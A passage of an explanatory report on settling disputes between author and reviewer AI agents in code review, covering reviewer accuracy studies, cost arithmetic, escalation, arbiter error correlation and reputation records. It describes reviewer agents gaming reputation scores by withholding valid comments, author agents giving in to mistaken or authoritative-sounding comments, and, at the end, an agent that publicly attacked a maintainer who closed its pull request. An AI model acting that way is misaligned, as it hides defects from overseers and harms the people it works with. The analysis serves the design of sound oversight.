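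Google also says that reviewers own and are responsible for the code they review. People on a team may have to maintain that code for years, and colleagues can ask them later why they let something through. A reviewer agent that stops existing at the end of the job has no such stake, so its authority has to come from a person or a written rule. For example, the reviewer agent should prevail if it cites the owners' decision to forbid new dependencies. But if it only predicts that the code will be hard to maintain, the author agent's judgement is worth about as much as the reviewer's.

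When both agents run on the same model and have read the same files, none of these reasons favours either side. The default then has to depend on how often the reviewer's comments are right and how much harm each kind of mistake does.

### How often AI reviewers are wrong

Three large studies seem to disagree about how good AI reviewers' comments are, largely because they count different things.

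| Study | What counts as success | Rate | What the measure misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* | The developer's reply accepts the comment | 36.4% | Comments that nobody replied to |
| Cynthia and colleagues | A person resolves the thread or says the problem is fixed | 70.7% | Whether the person resolved it by declining |
| *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* | The suggested code ends up in the project | 16.6% | Fixes made in a later pull request |

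The 56.3% rejection rate in *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* covers only the 31,073 CodeRabbit comments that drew a reply. CodeRabbit made 332,693 comments in the projects studied, so more than nine in ten drew no reply. Some developers who didn't reply probably agreed and fixed the code.

The labelling probably raised the figure too. GPT-5.1 sorted most of the replies, with instructions to count a reply as a rejection unless it clearly accepted the comment or called in another person by name. A developer who only asked CodeRabbit a question would therefore count as rejecting its advice.

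A rejection also doesn't prove that the comment was wrong. Of the 17,500 rejected comments, 42% were valid but unwanted, because the developer had either deliberately accepted a trade-off or preferred another way of writing the code. The other 58% were invalid, and most of those reported a problem that didn't exist. Invalid comments therefore made up about a third of the comments that received replies, and some of them were true but out of scope.

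Cynthia and colleagues counted 37,512 of 53,086 comments by Copilot, Cursor and Codex as useful, mostly because a person had marked the thread resolved. They acknowledge that this measure is imperfect, and an open thread doesn't always mean the developer rejected the advice. They read 470 discussions of unresolved comments, and in 114 of them the developer had accepted the advice but left the thread open. In 112, the developer defended an intentional design decision, and in 67 the suggestion was incorrect. Another 12 comments had missed a fix already in the code. One of these made the same mistake as comment A, and the developer replied that the check was four lines above.

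The dates in this study are also inconsistent. Cynthia and colleagues write that they collected the data in early 2026 but kept only pull requests created up to December 2023. That cut-off can hardly be right, because they selected projects with pull requests from after December 2024, when the newest of the tools appeared, and they cite individual pull requests dated 2024 and 2025. It is probably a slip for a later year. The percentages may well be accurate, but it's unclear which versions of the tools they describe, and *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* treats Copilot's reviews as the work of an agent only from May 2025.

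*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* uses a stricter measure and reports that projects adopted 56.5% of human reviewers' suggestions. So even suggestions from people often go unused, although the gap in adoption rates between people and agents is large.

A team can't judge from any of these rates how far to trust its own reviewer agent. The rates also go out of date quickly. CodeRabbit's acceptance rate rose by about half a percentage point a month until the data ended in September 2025, so it is probably higher now. A team would do better to have someone check a hundred of its agent's recent comments against the code.

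### What a wrong default costs

Suppose a team has done this and knows that a comment is valid with probability v, where "valid" means that the author ought to act on it. Let m be the cost of missing a real defect, and a the average cost of acting on a mistaken comment. (Here a is a cost, not the share of comments accepted, as in the earlier arithmetic.) If the author doesn't check the comment, the expected losses are

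comply: (1 − v) × a, and refuse: v × m.

Complying is better when (1 − v)a is less than vm, which simplifies to v > a/(a + m).

In an invented example, 40% of review comments are correct (v = 0.4), complying with a mistaken comment loses 5 (a = 5), and refusing a correct one loses 10 (m = 10). The threshold is 5/15, or one third, so the author should comply even though most of the comments are mistaken. Complying loses 0.6 × 5 = 3 on average, while refusing loses 0.4 × 10 = 4. A perfect check would avoid both losses, so checking is worth up to 3, the amount the author would otherwise lose by complying.

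Real checks are sometimes wrong. If a check is right 90% of the time for valid and mistaken comments alike, the author loses a tenth of 4 by missing defects and a tenth of 3 by making bad edits, or 0.7 in total. The check is therefore worth up to 2.3. With these losses, a check that is right less than about 57% of the time is worse than complying, even if it takes no effort.

The value of *a* depends on how often giving way does harm. If a broken function counts as a loss of 50 but giving way breaks something only one time in ten, *a* is 5 plus the loss from needless edits. In Bui's runs, between 6% and 14% of needless edits were false reversals, which suggests that *a* may be fairly low for current agents. An author agent that gives way easily can therefore be acting reasonably, but it goes wrong when it gives way on a matter that a quick test would have settled.

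A single v for all comments is crude, and a team might hope to estimate it for each one. *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?* tried to predict rejection from the comment and the diff. GPT-5.1 had F1 scores of only 6% to 24% without training for the task. The best small model trained on past replies reached 76%, but if developers reject 56% of comments, a program that predicts rejection every time scores 72%. Developers hadn't rejected about a third of the comments that the trained model flagged, so an orchestrator that hid every flagged comment would cause missed corrections. It would be safer to use the predictions to decide which comments to check first.

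### Security and style

It might seem natural to trust reviewer agents more on some subjects than on others. The CodeRabbit data give little support for that. Among the types of comment with at least 400 examples, acceptance ranged only from 32% to 40%, and comments about how the code works did about as well as comments about how easy it is to maintain. The costs differ far more. Keeping v at 0.4 and inventing costs for three kinds of comment gives:

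| Kind of comment | Missed defect (m) | Mistaken edit (a) | Loss if complying | Loss if refusing | Most a check is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary bug | 10 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Security | 100 | 50 | 30 | 40 | 30 |

In disagreements about style, the author's version should stand. A slightly worse name does almost no harm, while an edit sends the change through another round of review. It also isn't worth having an agent investigate the question. If the team cares about the point, it can settle it by adding a rule to its formatter.

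The ordinary bug and the security flaw have the same threshold of one third, so complying is the better choice for both under the formula. But checking is worth ten times as much for the security comment, because a mistake in either direction does so much harm. Refusing a correct comment leaves a hole in the software, and complying with a mistaken one could remove a protection, as when an author agent deletes a permission check in response to a mistaken comment about it.

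Because the stakes are high, neither side should win a security dispute without a test. Until the dispute is settled, the reviewer agent should prevail on whether the change can merge, and the author agent on what the code says. The change waits, so the shared code stays as it was, and nobody makes an edit because of an unverified comment. If a test can't settle the dispute, the orchestrator hands it to someone else. It should do so immediately if the change is an urgent security fix, since waiting leaves users exposed.

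The orchestrator also has to decide which row of the table applies. It should rely on which files the change touches rather than on how the reviewer agent classifies its own comments, because a reviewer agent that called every comment a security issue could hold up any change. A team can list the directories that handle logins, payments and permissions, apply the strict default there, and let the author's choices stand on matters of taste everywhere else.

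## Escalation to a third party

Escalation means handing a dispute to someone other than the author and the reviewer. The third party may mediate, give an opinion or make the decision.

Suppose the reviewer still insists on comment D, the configurable waiting scheme, after the author has declined it with reasons. If the author escalates, the third party knows about the objection, and the reviewer knows that someone else is looking at it. An owner of the code might then overrule the reviewer, side with the reviewer, or find a version that both accept. The author could instead add another reviewer, who brings a new opinion but may never look at the argument over D and has no special power to end it. The author could also bypass the reviewer by getting a colleague's approval without mentioning the objection, but then the change merges and the reviewer never gets an answer.

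An orchestrator can bypass a reviewer without anyone intending it. Reviewer agents' verdicts vary from run to run, so a program that restarts the review after each objection will eventually get an approval and merge the change.

### Google's ladder

Google's guide gives an order of steps for settling a disagreement:

1. The author and reviewer try to reach consensus, using the guide's own rules.
2. If that proves difficult, they meet or hold a video call, and record the outcome as a comment on the change for future readers.
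3. If they still disagree, they escalate. They can widen the discussion to the team, or bring in a technical lead, a maintainer of the code or an engineering manager.

Meanwhile, the change must not sit idle because the author and reviewer can't agree. Tech in Japan's *How to conduct a code review*, a translated copy, repeats this warning. Tidyverse's *Handling pushback* adapts the third step for a smaller group by having a third team member review the review comments and the wider team discuss only the complicated cases.

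This order makes sense for people because each step takes more of somebody's time. Among agents, the first step is weak. Bui's coding agents made needless edits after more than half of the mistaken complaints they received, so an author agent will often reach "consensus" by giving in, and escalation that requires the author to refuse would rarely start. The orchestrator needs a trigger that doesn't depend on refusal. For example, it could flag any edit that responds to a claimed bug when no test failed before the edit. That would catch an author agent adding the null check for comment A.

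The second step works among people because it brings out missing information. Chromium's *Respectful Code Reviews* observes that a "bad" change usually means one party knows something the other doesn't, and that a quick conversation reveals this faster than messages with long delays. It recommends a conversation even more strongly when two reviewers disagree. Agents don't have those delays, and a video call between them would be one more exchange of text. They can usefully swap material, such as the author agent's test results and the files that the reviewer agent relied on.

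Recording the outcome matters more for agents than for people, because a later reviewer agent may suggest D again unless it can read the decision.

### When the reviewer is missing

Chromium tells authors at an impasse to step back and, if possible, talk face to face rather than try to work around a reviewer. Authors should also generally wait for approval from every reviewer who commented, even if they have already addressed the comments. If a change is urgent and a reviewer is away, the author may submit it and send the reviewer a note that explains the urgency and shows that the author has considered the reviewer's opinions and will act promptly on further comments. Chromium's *Code Reviews* also lets authors add different reviewers when the first one doesn't respond. So an unanswered request is grounds for adding a different reviewer, but an objection is not.

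Under the rules that Walther added to the nixpkgs project, a reviewer who submits a blocking review should also be available to discuss the change and look at it again. If the reviewer abandons the review, the person merging the change may dismiss it after what they judge to be a reasonable time.

The *Code review* document for Carbon, an experimental programming language, avoids the problem by asking reviewers not to use GitHub's "Request changes" option. That option blocks the merge until the original reviewer approves, even if someone else has since approved. Nixpkgs requires the same option for blocking comments, so it needs a way to dismiss them.

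A reviewer agent may be unavailable because its job has ended or because it has no way to read replies. The orchestrator can start a replacement in seconds and give it the original comment, the evidence and the author's answer. If the replacement reproduces the failure, the comment stands. If it can't, the orchestrator can reasonably dismiss the comment as undemonstrated and record why. The orchestrator should allow only one replacement per comment and always show it the old objection, to avoid rerunning the review until some agent approves.

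### Who has the last word

Large open-source projects have no engineering manager, so they need another person or group to settle disputes. LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, used to rely on its founder, Chris Lattner. *LLVM Project Governance* (Bieneman, 2024) sets out the arrangement that replaced him with elected area teams as the final decision makers.

According to LLVM's *Project Governance*, the project now has four teams, each with three to nine members who serve for a year. A team collects significant disagreements from pull requests to discuss at its meetings, and first looks for a next step or missing information. It then mediates, and may reach a solution that neither side proposed. The team makes the decision itself only if the sides can't agree. The project council, made up of the teams' chairs, can overrule a team by a two-thirds majority. Teams must also publish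 a timeline for each decision, on the view that a quick refusal is often better than an indefinite "maybe".

The Rust Project, which develops the Rust programming language, has separate processes for disagreements and conflicts. Its *Moderation, disagreements, and conflicts* defines disagreements as disputes about facts or technical choices, and conflicts as disputes about how people get on. Conflicts and unclear cases go to a moderation team. The Leadership Council can settle disagreements between teams by picking an existing option, devising a new one, or deciding only whose responsibility the question is. It uses this power sparingly and, under the Rust Project's *Leadership Council*, almost never decides against a team's wishes.

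Carbon's first step is to bring in another person, preferably an owner, or to put the specific question to a wider forum. This is meant to add perspectives, and Carbon's guide warns against turning reviews into votes. If the two sides still can't agree, the change becomes a formal proposal. This process is slow, so the project expects it to be rare. Everyone must commit to the eventual decision, including an author who has to write code they argued against.

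These bodies suit questions like D, where someone has to say what the project's goals are, but they would be far too elaborate for comment A. Two of their practices would still help at any scale. LLVM's teams look for missing information before they judge, and Rust's Council can decide who should answer a question without answering it itself. A third agent could do both with no authority of its own. It could refer claims about behaviour to a test, claims about style to the written rules, and claims about scope to an owner.

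### What developers report about conflict

Google's guide and the projects' rules describe how disputes should end. *Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review* (2022) asked 22 developers about their own experience and grouped their answers by theme. The developers saw conflicts in review as common and normal. Conflicts harmed the review, but could also improve the result when people resolved them constructively. The study also found that conflicts were hard to separate from the code, developers, team and organisation involved.

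Interviews are a good way to learn about events that leave no trace in a review tool. If an author makes an edit under pressure, or quietly asks a friendlier colleague for approval, the thread looks just like one that ended in agreement, and only the people involved can report the difference.

Twenty-two interviews can't show how often such things happen across the industry. Each interview also gives only one side of an argument. A developer who remembers a reviewer forcing a pointless edit may have been wrong about the code, and there is no way to check this from the interview.

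With agents, the situation is nearly the reverse. The orchestrator has every message, so a team can count the disputes and rerun them with a different rule or model. Asking an author agent afterwards why it conceded is less useful, because it may give a plausible explanation that isn't the real reason.

### What makes a third party useful

A technical lead can end a dispute partly because the organisation has given them the power to. An orchestrator can end the loop by making a third agent's verdict final, but that doesn't give the agent authority to decide what the team wants. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to name the person or role that owns each consequential decision, such as a merge, because otherwise no one is accountable for the verdict. For D, that means a human owner or a rule the owner has written.

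A third party may also know something that neither side knows. For example, a lead might remember that a customer's server needs longer waits. A third agent that reads the same files as the other two has no such advantage at first. The orchestrator can give it one by providing both sides' evidence, a place to run code, and access to files that neither agent opened.

Escalation also takes up the third party's time. People hesitate to trouble a busy manager, which filters out weak appeals before anyone hears them, but agents don't hesitate in this way. Suppose a team's agents make 300 changes a week, each change gets four comments, and the agents contest one comment in ten. If a person spends five minutes on each of the resulting 120 disputes, they take ten hours a week. If tests settle 90 of them first, the remaining 30 take two and a half hours.

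The orchestrator therefore has to filter appeals, for example by refusing any that lack evidence. It also has to monitor the supervisor's workload. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends recording how often people approve without opening the available evidence. A supervisor who does that fifty times a day has the authority to settle disputes but adds no knowledge or independent judgement.

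### Third agents that share the first one's mistakes

A third agent is most likely to fall short on independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) measured how often model judges make the same mistakes when choosing the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time on one test set, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

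The effect on an appeal is easy to work out. If two judges have the same error rate e, and their errors have correlation ρ, then

chance that the second is wrong when the first is wrong = e + ρ(1 − e).

With independent errors (ρ = 0) and an error rate of 8%, an arbiter would repeat the first judge's mistake 8% of the time. With ρ = 0.56, it would do so about 60% of the time. An appeal would then still overturn some wrong rejections of correct code, but far fewer than the 92% expected with independent errors.

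Choosing an arbiter from a different company may not reduce shared errors much. Hossain and colleagues found that errors were about as correlated between frontier judges from different providers (0.42) as between three Gemini models (0.40). The evidence conflicts, though, because *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more shared errors among models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Both papers found that accurate models were especially prone to sharing errors. Weaker open-weight judges shared few errors with the frontier ones (0.07) but were right only about two-thirds of the time, so using them as sole arbiters would mostly replace shared mistakes with new ones.

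The figures from Hossain and colleagues concern preferences between two answers, and *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* analysed multiple-choice questions, so the correlations for disputes over code could be higher or lower. A person doesn't share a model's training, but one who reads only the agents' summary can still adopt their mistake.

### How well arbiter agents judge code

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports the experiment closest to arbitration. One model solved a programming problem and argued for its solution, a critic agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the judge received only the solver's solution and argument. On code, adding the critic raised the judge's macro-F1, a score that weights correct and incorrect solutions equally, by 14 percentage points for one pair of models. For the other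 two pairs, the differences (+1.4 and −0.2 points) were small enough to be chance.

The critic helped only when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims. A team that uses its strongest model as the arbiter may therefore gain little from having the other two argue. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, so an arbiter probably needs each side's opening case but not the rest of the thread.

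Adding agents can also make judgement worse. Aly, Assaf and Kobti (2026), in *When Is a Multi-Agent Code Judge Actually Grounded?*, tested a three-agent judge on pairs of programs, one correct and one with a subtle bug. The first agent formed an opinion of each program, the second turned that opinion into claims, and the third checked the claims without seeing the first agent's reasoning. Together they picked the correct program 20.7% of the time, compared with 73.4% when the same small Qwen model was asked directly.

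The three-agent judge often declared a tie because it had asked the same questions about both programs. When Aly and colleagues had it decline those comparisons, it was right on 36.9% of the remaining half, still far below the single model.

The failure shows what the arbiter should ask in an appeal. For comment A, "Does the function handle null?" gets the same answer with or without the extra check. A better question is "Which input makes the original fail and the edited version succeed?" If the arbiter finds such an input, the reviewer was right, and if the two versions behave identically on every input, the edit fixes nothing.

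Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Verdict*, trained a model to answer this sort of question. Their verifier, Arbiter, reads a competition problem and a program, then tries to write an input that makes the program fail. Training raised the share of faulty programs it broke from 40.61% to 62.67%. A valid failing input proves a defect, but failing to find one does not prove the program correct, and Arbiter still missed more than a third of the faulty programs.

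They also tried rewarding the model only for correct verdicts. It almost stopped testing, going from 4.9 tool calls per attempt to fewer than one, and its verdicts were right only 56% to 58% of the time. A team that asks an arbiter agent for a ruling should also ask for the input behind it. Competition problems, however, have unusually exact specifications. "Retry up to three times" is exact enough to test comment B, but much everyday code has no specification that clear.

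Researchers already use arbiter models to settle disagreements between other models' labels, and agent protocols could usefully borrow the arbiters' instructions. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026), the arbiter gets the original material and each judge model's label, reasons and doubts, but not the judges' names. It may not count votes or defer to any judge, and it can reach a conclusion that none of them proposed. For code review, an orchestrator could likewise label the two positions "1" and "2" instead of "author" and "reviewer".

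*Structured AI Demonstrations and Student LLM Use in Engineering Mechanics* (2026) used a similar arbiter, Claude Fable 5, to classify students' answers, and checked whether it favoured the model from its own maker. The arbiter's rulings overlapped least with that model's labels (0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.77 and 0.81 for the other two models). This is mild evidence against favouritism, but the overlap doesn't show whether the rulings were right.

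### How often agents ask for help

Coding agents rarely stop to ask a person anything. *SWE-chat* (2026), a study of real users' sessions, found that Claude Code asked for clarification in 3.0% to 3.2% of turns, while users objected to its work after roughly 46% of prompts. In *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, GPT-5.6 Sol asked a question in 22.2% of cases and requested permission in another 10.1%. The test presumably contains many more situations that call for a question than ordinary work does. None of these figures covers disputes between author and reviewer agents.

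Agents ask for help more often when they have a dedicated way to do so. In *Knowing When to Stop*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents repair tasks and put obstacles in their way, such as a folder they had no permission to edit. When only outside help could remove the obstacle, the agents gathered enough evidence to know this in 98.6% of runs, but in 34.0% of runs they kept going until they had used up their 80 steps. Adding a tool for escalating to a person cut that share to 6.7%, though it also led to a few escalations on tasks where a retry would have worked.

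Qwen3-Coder-30B rarely used the tool, so a monitor outside the agent watched for the telltale signs and prompted the model to review the remaining work. After the researchers removed the obstacle, the model's success rate was 21.8% with the monitor and 7.6% without it. An orchestrator should therefore be able to start an escalation itself. The right moment will be harder to recognise in a dispute than with a locked folder, where the error message shows what is wrong. A limit on rounds is a cruder signal, but any program can apply it.

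When asking for help, the agents nearly always named the obstacle and the help they needed. But in 35.7% of requests, they only partly described what they had done and verified, which whoever takes over needs to know.

### A handover for comment A

Suppose the reviewer agent refuses to drop comment A after the author agent has pointed to line 2. A useful handover would look like this:

```
Disputed claim:   url can be null when line 6 runs (comment A, blocking)
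Position 1:       Line 1 gives url no default, and line 6 passes it
                  to fetchFile.
Position 2:       Line 2 returns first if url is null, and nothing
                  changes url between lines 2 and 6.
Checks run:       download(null) returned null; fetchFile not called.
                  download() returned null; fetchFile not called.
Not checked:      download(""), an empty address.
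State of change:  Line 2 unchanged. Fix for comment B done and tested.
Decision needed:  Is there an input that reaches line 6 as null?
                  Yes: give the input. No: close A as "Incorrect".
If no answer:     Close A after one hour and record the reason.
```

The orchestrator fills in the checks from its own logs, so neither agent can report a test that it didn't run. The line for what nobody has checked is easy to leave out, but it may be the most useful one here. An empty address isn't null, so it gets past line 2 and reaches `fetchFile`. An arbiter who notices this may have found a real problem, but that problem belongs in a new comment with its own evidence and doesn't make comment A correct.

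The last field keeps the change from stalling. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026), a proposed standard for mixed teams, likewise lets an agent ask a person a question with fixed options and a default that applies if no answer comes in time. Closing A by default is safe because two test results support it. For a security comment, the default should be to keep waiting and alert someone else, since silence from a busy supervisor isn't approval. The Rust lang team does let a decision stand if nobody raises a concern during a final comment period, but that period begins only after enough members have ticked a box in favour.

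In practice, comment A shouldn't reach a person, because the tests and a third agent can settle it. Comment D needs a person but hardly any evidence. The orchestrator can ask the code's owner, "Should callers be able to choose the waiting scheme?", merge the change without the feature in the meantime, and record the answer where the next reviewer agent will read it.

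## Courtesy, status and reputation

Several norms exist because people in a review care how the other side words things. Reviewers should be polite and comment on the code, never on its author. Both sides should assume that the other is competent and means well. If a thread gets heated, they should leave it and talk directly.

*Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review* reproduces a message from the Linux kernel mailing list that breaks most of these norms. The sender, who was upset, called part of a contribution "crap" and dismissed the reasons for it as "completely bogus". The message also made the useful point that one understandable conditional would have been enough. The contributor could check that claim, but first had to separate it from the hostile remarks.

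### Google's survey of bad experiences

The research definition of "pushback" as perceived unnecessary conflict comes from Egelman and colleagues, who interviewed 14 Google developers and surveyed 1,317. They compared the survey answers with three measures from the review logs: the number of rounds, the reviewers' active time and the author's active time. For each measure, they flagged the reviews in the highest tenth.

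The measures caught most of the reviews that had left authors with bad feelings, such as frustration. But they also flagged many reviews that hadn't, so a long review is only weak evidence that it caused bad feelings.

The causes of trouble that developers named included requests without a rationale and reviewers who withheld approval for too long or asked for excessive changes. Requests without a rationale also cause trouble between agents because they lead to unchecked edits, and excessive requests lead to needless ones.

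### Who gets the worse reviews

Murphy-Hill and colleagues followed this up with a study of more than two million Google reviews. According to the summary in *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), female, non-White or older code authors received more pushback (in the research sense) than male, White or younger ones with similar seniority and tenure. Senior engineers had about 62% lower odds of high pushback than junior ones. For example, if 10% of junior engineers' reviews had high pushback, about 4% of comparable reviews for senior engineers would. *Automatic Bias Detection in Source Code Review* (Alebachew and Brown, 2025) cites the study's estimate that the excess pushback wasted over 1,000 hours of programmers' time a day.

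Such data can't show whether reviewers treat the same code differently depending on its author's seniority, because senior engineers may write better code or get different tasks. Butler and colleagues tested this with 447 engineers at Microsoft, who each reviewed the same four pieces of code. For each piece, they randomly labelled the author as Level 1 or Principal, and as having used AI or not. Reviewers rated the code about 0.15 standard deviations lower under the junior label, and the author's competence about 0.18 lower. Senior and junior reviewers showed the same bias. Butler and colleagues estimate very roughly that this bias could explain a third of the gap at Google.

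The junior label didn't change how many comments reviewers left, but the count doesn't measure how harsh the comments were. The AI label had no detectable effect on any outcome, in a group where 98% used AI to write code.

The evidence on gender is less consistent in open-source projects. *Code Reviews in Open Source Projects* (2022) found that women took part in reviews significantly less than men in 11 of 14 datasets. Women whose profiles didn't reveal their gender had better odds of acceptance in three projects that use Gerrit, but worse odds in all four groups of GitHub projects. Women waited longer for reviews in three datasets and less time in seven.

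### What courtesy does, and whether agents need it

One function of courtesy is to protect people's feelings, partly because developers sometimes leave open-source projects after conflicts in review. Whether language models have anything like feelings is an open question, but an author agent can't quit the project, and the orchestrator can restart it after any review, however rude. An agent loop can therefore run without this protection, but people still need it when an agent writes to them.

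Courtesy also keeps people communicating. An author who expects an insult may skim the comments, put off replying or avoid that reviewer next time. With agents, though, politeness can obscure what a comment asks for. Suppose the reviewer wrote comment B as "Could we perhaps have another look at the count on line 9?" A colleague would probably understand that line 9 has a bug. An author agent might treat the request as optional, or look at the count and report that it has done so. A plain claim works better for agents. The Superpowers skill applies the same idea to replies by banning effusive agreement.

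The third function is to offset rank. A junior developer may find it hard to tell a principal engineer that line 2 already has the null check, but it is easier if the engineer asked about the check instead of demanding one. Agents have no careers to worry about, but they often respond to claims of rank in the text they read.

### Confident wording and claimed authority

Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave Qwen3.5-27B multiple-choice questions that it almost always answers correctly, each with a note recommending a wrong option. Attributing the note to a professor or the session's organiser, instead of another participant, raised the error rate by 10 to 27 percentage points. So did writing "The answer is B" instead of "I think the answer is probably B, but I am not sure." The professor and the organiser had nearly the same effect.

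Kumar and Chopra (2026), in *Authority Bias in Language Models*, found a similar effect in more models. When a note attributed a wrong answer to "the verified source", every model except Gemini 3.1 Pro, seven of the eight tested, dropped between 45% and 88% of its correct answers. The same wrong answer usually had less effect when it came from a user who claimed to be an expert, so training a model not to flatter users may not stop it from deferring to sources. This matters for code review because a reviewer agent's comment may reach the author agent as tool output, which could look more like a source than a colleague's opinion.

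Two further studies support this. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) lists commands, formal tone and appeals to authority among the most persuasive ways to state a belief to a model. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) found that models generally yielded more to an assertive user than to a neutral one, and most to a user who claimed expertise in the field, though the pattern differed between models.

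However, the evidence on rank is mixed. Ni cites a study of 14 models in which confidence and an external source had large effects but expertise and hierarchy barely mattered, and another in which claimed expertise had little effect. In *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026), agents followed a stated norm 80% to 88% of the time, whether it came from an executive or from "a few people" who had mentioned it casually. Conformity was so high that rank could have added little.

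So confident wording probably does sway many models, while a job title sways some and not others. None of these experiments used review comments on code that the model could run, and the effects may well be smaller there. But removing titles and tone costs almost nothing. Suppose the reviewer agent words comment A like this: "As the principal engineer for this module, I can confirm that `url` is null here. Add the check." The orchestrator could require separate fields instead, and pass on only these:

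```
Claim:     url can be null at line 6
Evidence:  none given
```

The exception is a decision that depends on who makes it. If a code owner asks for the configurable waiting in comment D, the request needs a label showing the author agent that it comes from an owner. The orchestrator should add this label from its own list of owners, so that no agent can label itself an owner.

The orchestrator also controls where a comment appears. In Ni's experiment, a wrong note with a persuasive false argument led to a 67% error rate when it came before the question and 40% when it came after the answer options. A wrong note without an argument did more harm in the later position. If the same holds for code, an author agent should read the function before it reads a comment that argues a point about it.

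### What keeps human pushback honest

The written norms don't prevent an author from objecting to every comment, or a reviewer from blocking every change. People mostly refrain because it would hurt their standing with their colleagues.

Disputes during code review can hurt developers' reputations. *Interpersonal Conflicts During Code Review* cites research showing that developers form lasting impressions of each other during reviews, and that open-source developers with a good reputation get faster feedback and have more of their changes accepted. Colleagues also remember how the last dispute ended. Arguing takes time people would rather spend on something else, and whoever insisted on a bad edit may have to explain it when the software fails.

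*Engagement in Code Review* (2025) found that engineers treat accountability as a kind of social contract when a colleague reviews their code, but feel accountable only to their own standards when a language model reviews it. If a second model also replaces the author, the exchange no longer involves any engineer's standards.

| What restrains people | What an agent team has | A possible substitute |
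|---|---|---|
| Reputation | Nothing, if every review starts a fresh agent | A record for each combination of model and instructions |
| Memory of past disputes | Only the text that the orchestrator passes on | A searchable file of rulings, with reasons |
| The cost of one's own time | A bill that the team pays and the agent doesn't feel | A fixed allowance of comments and rounds |
| Responsibility for later failures | Nobody, unless the team names someone | A named person, and a link from each bug to the review that missed it |

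A comment limit can imitate a human reviewer's limited time fairly well, because an agent that may post only five comments has to choose which ones to post. Responsibility is the hardest to replace. A team can trace a bug back to a reviewer agent and change its instructions, but the agent loses nothing, so the threat of blame can't make it more careful beforehand.

### A record of upheld and rejected comments

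A reputation record would list each comment and what became of it. It is essential to include who or what decided the outcome. Atlassian trained a classifier on more than 53,000 comments that its AI code reviewer had made during in-house trials, and counted a comment as successful if the author later changed the line it was attached to. That is a reasonable measure when the authors are people who ignore bad advice. But an author agent that gave in to comment A would raise the reviewer agent's score, a problem that Morton's count of replies to Sashiko shares. The record should count a comment as upheld only if a test, an arbiter or a person has confirmed it.

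The models shouldn't do the scoring either. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, one method had models only count public events, such as a factual claim that the record verified, while ordinary code computed the trust scores. The method adapts the beta reputation system, whose usual formula, for u upheld and r rejected comments, gives

score = (u + 1) / (u + r + 2).

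A new reviewer agent starts with a score of 0.5. An agent with 18 comments upheld and 2 rejected scores 19/22, or about 0.86. The code shrinks the old counts by a fixed factor before adding new evidence, which would suit review because a vendor can replace the model behind a reviewer agent at any time. In the example, B would count as upheld and A as rejected. C and D should not affect the score, since declining a preference or an unwanted feature doesn't show that the reviewer got a fact wrong.

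*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes graduated authority, under which agents with a poor record work under stricter limits. A team could let a reviewer agent with a high accuracy score block a merge without supporting evidence, and require a failing test from one with a low score. The author agent shouldn't see the score, because "This reviewer is right 86% of the time" is another claim of authority and would pressure the agent to accept the 14% of comments that are wrong as well.

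### How a record could teach silence

One objection to scoring reviewer agents is that they can protect their scores by saying less. *Intelligent AI Delegation* describes a similar tactic, in which agents inflate their reputations by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks.

Suppose a reviewer agent drafts ten comments, seven valid and three mistaken. If it posts them all, it scores 8/12, or 0.67. If it withholds the five it is least sure of, three mistaken and two valid, it posts five valid comments and scores 6/7, or 0.86. Its score rises, but the author never hears about two real defects. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (2026) points out that a pipeline can raise its precision in the same way, by dropping comments that are likely to be wrong, and that the precision figure doesn't show how many of the dropped comments were right.

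Vendors already encourage AI reviewers to withhold some comments. GitHub's *60 million Copilot code reviews and counting* says "Silence is better than noise" and reports that Copilot makes no comment in 29% of reviews. Some of those changes must have been fine, but the percentage doesn't show how many. Greptile, another AI reviewer, learns to suppress the kinds of comment that a team ignores or votes down. Its documentation uses the example of comments about missing semicolons, which do little harm if suppressed. A team in a hurry might also ignore warnings about permissions, and the tool could learn to suppress those too.

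This preference makes sense when people read the comments. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) argues that engineers will abandon an automated tool that wastes their time on false alarms, so in practice they care more about precision than about how many defects it finds. An author agent won't abandon the tool, so a team of agents can tolerate more false alarms than a team of people if the author agent checks comments before acting on them.

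The missed defects are also harder to count. *Harden and Catch* points out that engineers' decisions to accept or reject reports reveal precision, but measuring what a test misses would require complete knowledge of how the software should behave. A team can learn something about the misses by planting bugs. For example, it could put `>=` back on line 9 of the finished retry function, send the change to the reviewer agent and see whether comment B reappears. It can also save withheld comments and have someone check a sample.

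The danger depends on who uses the score. If it goes into the reviewer agent's instructions or training, the agent is rewarded for staying silent. If only the orchestrator sees the score and uses it to decide how much evidence to demand, the reviewer agent has no reason to protect it, but also no incentive to improve. The record would then measure the agent's performance without acting as a reputation in the human sense.

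### The agent that attacked a maintainer

On 9 February 2026, an agent with the username crabby-rathbun, running on the agent platform OpenClaw, opened a pull request to matplotlib, a widely used Python plotting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed it two days later because the project doesn't accept contributions from autonomous agents. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name. Manita and Amari give the dates in *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (2026).

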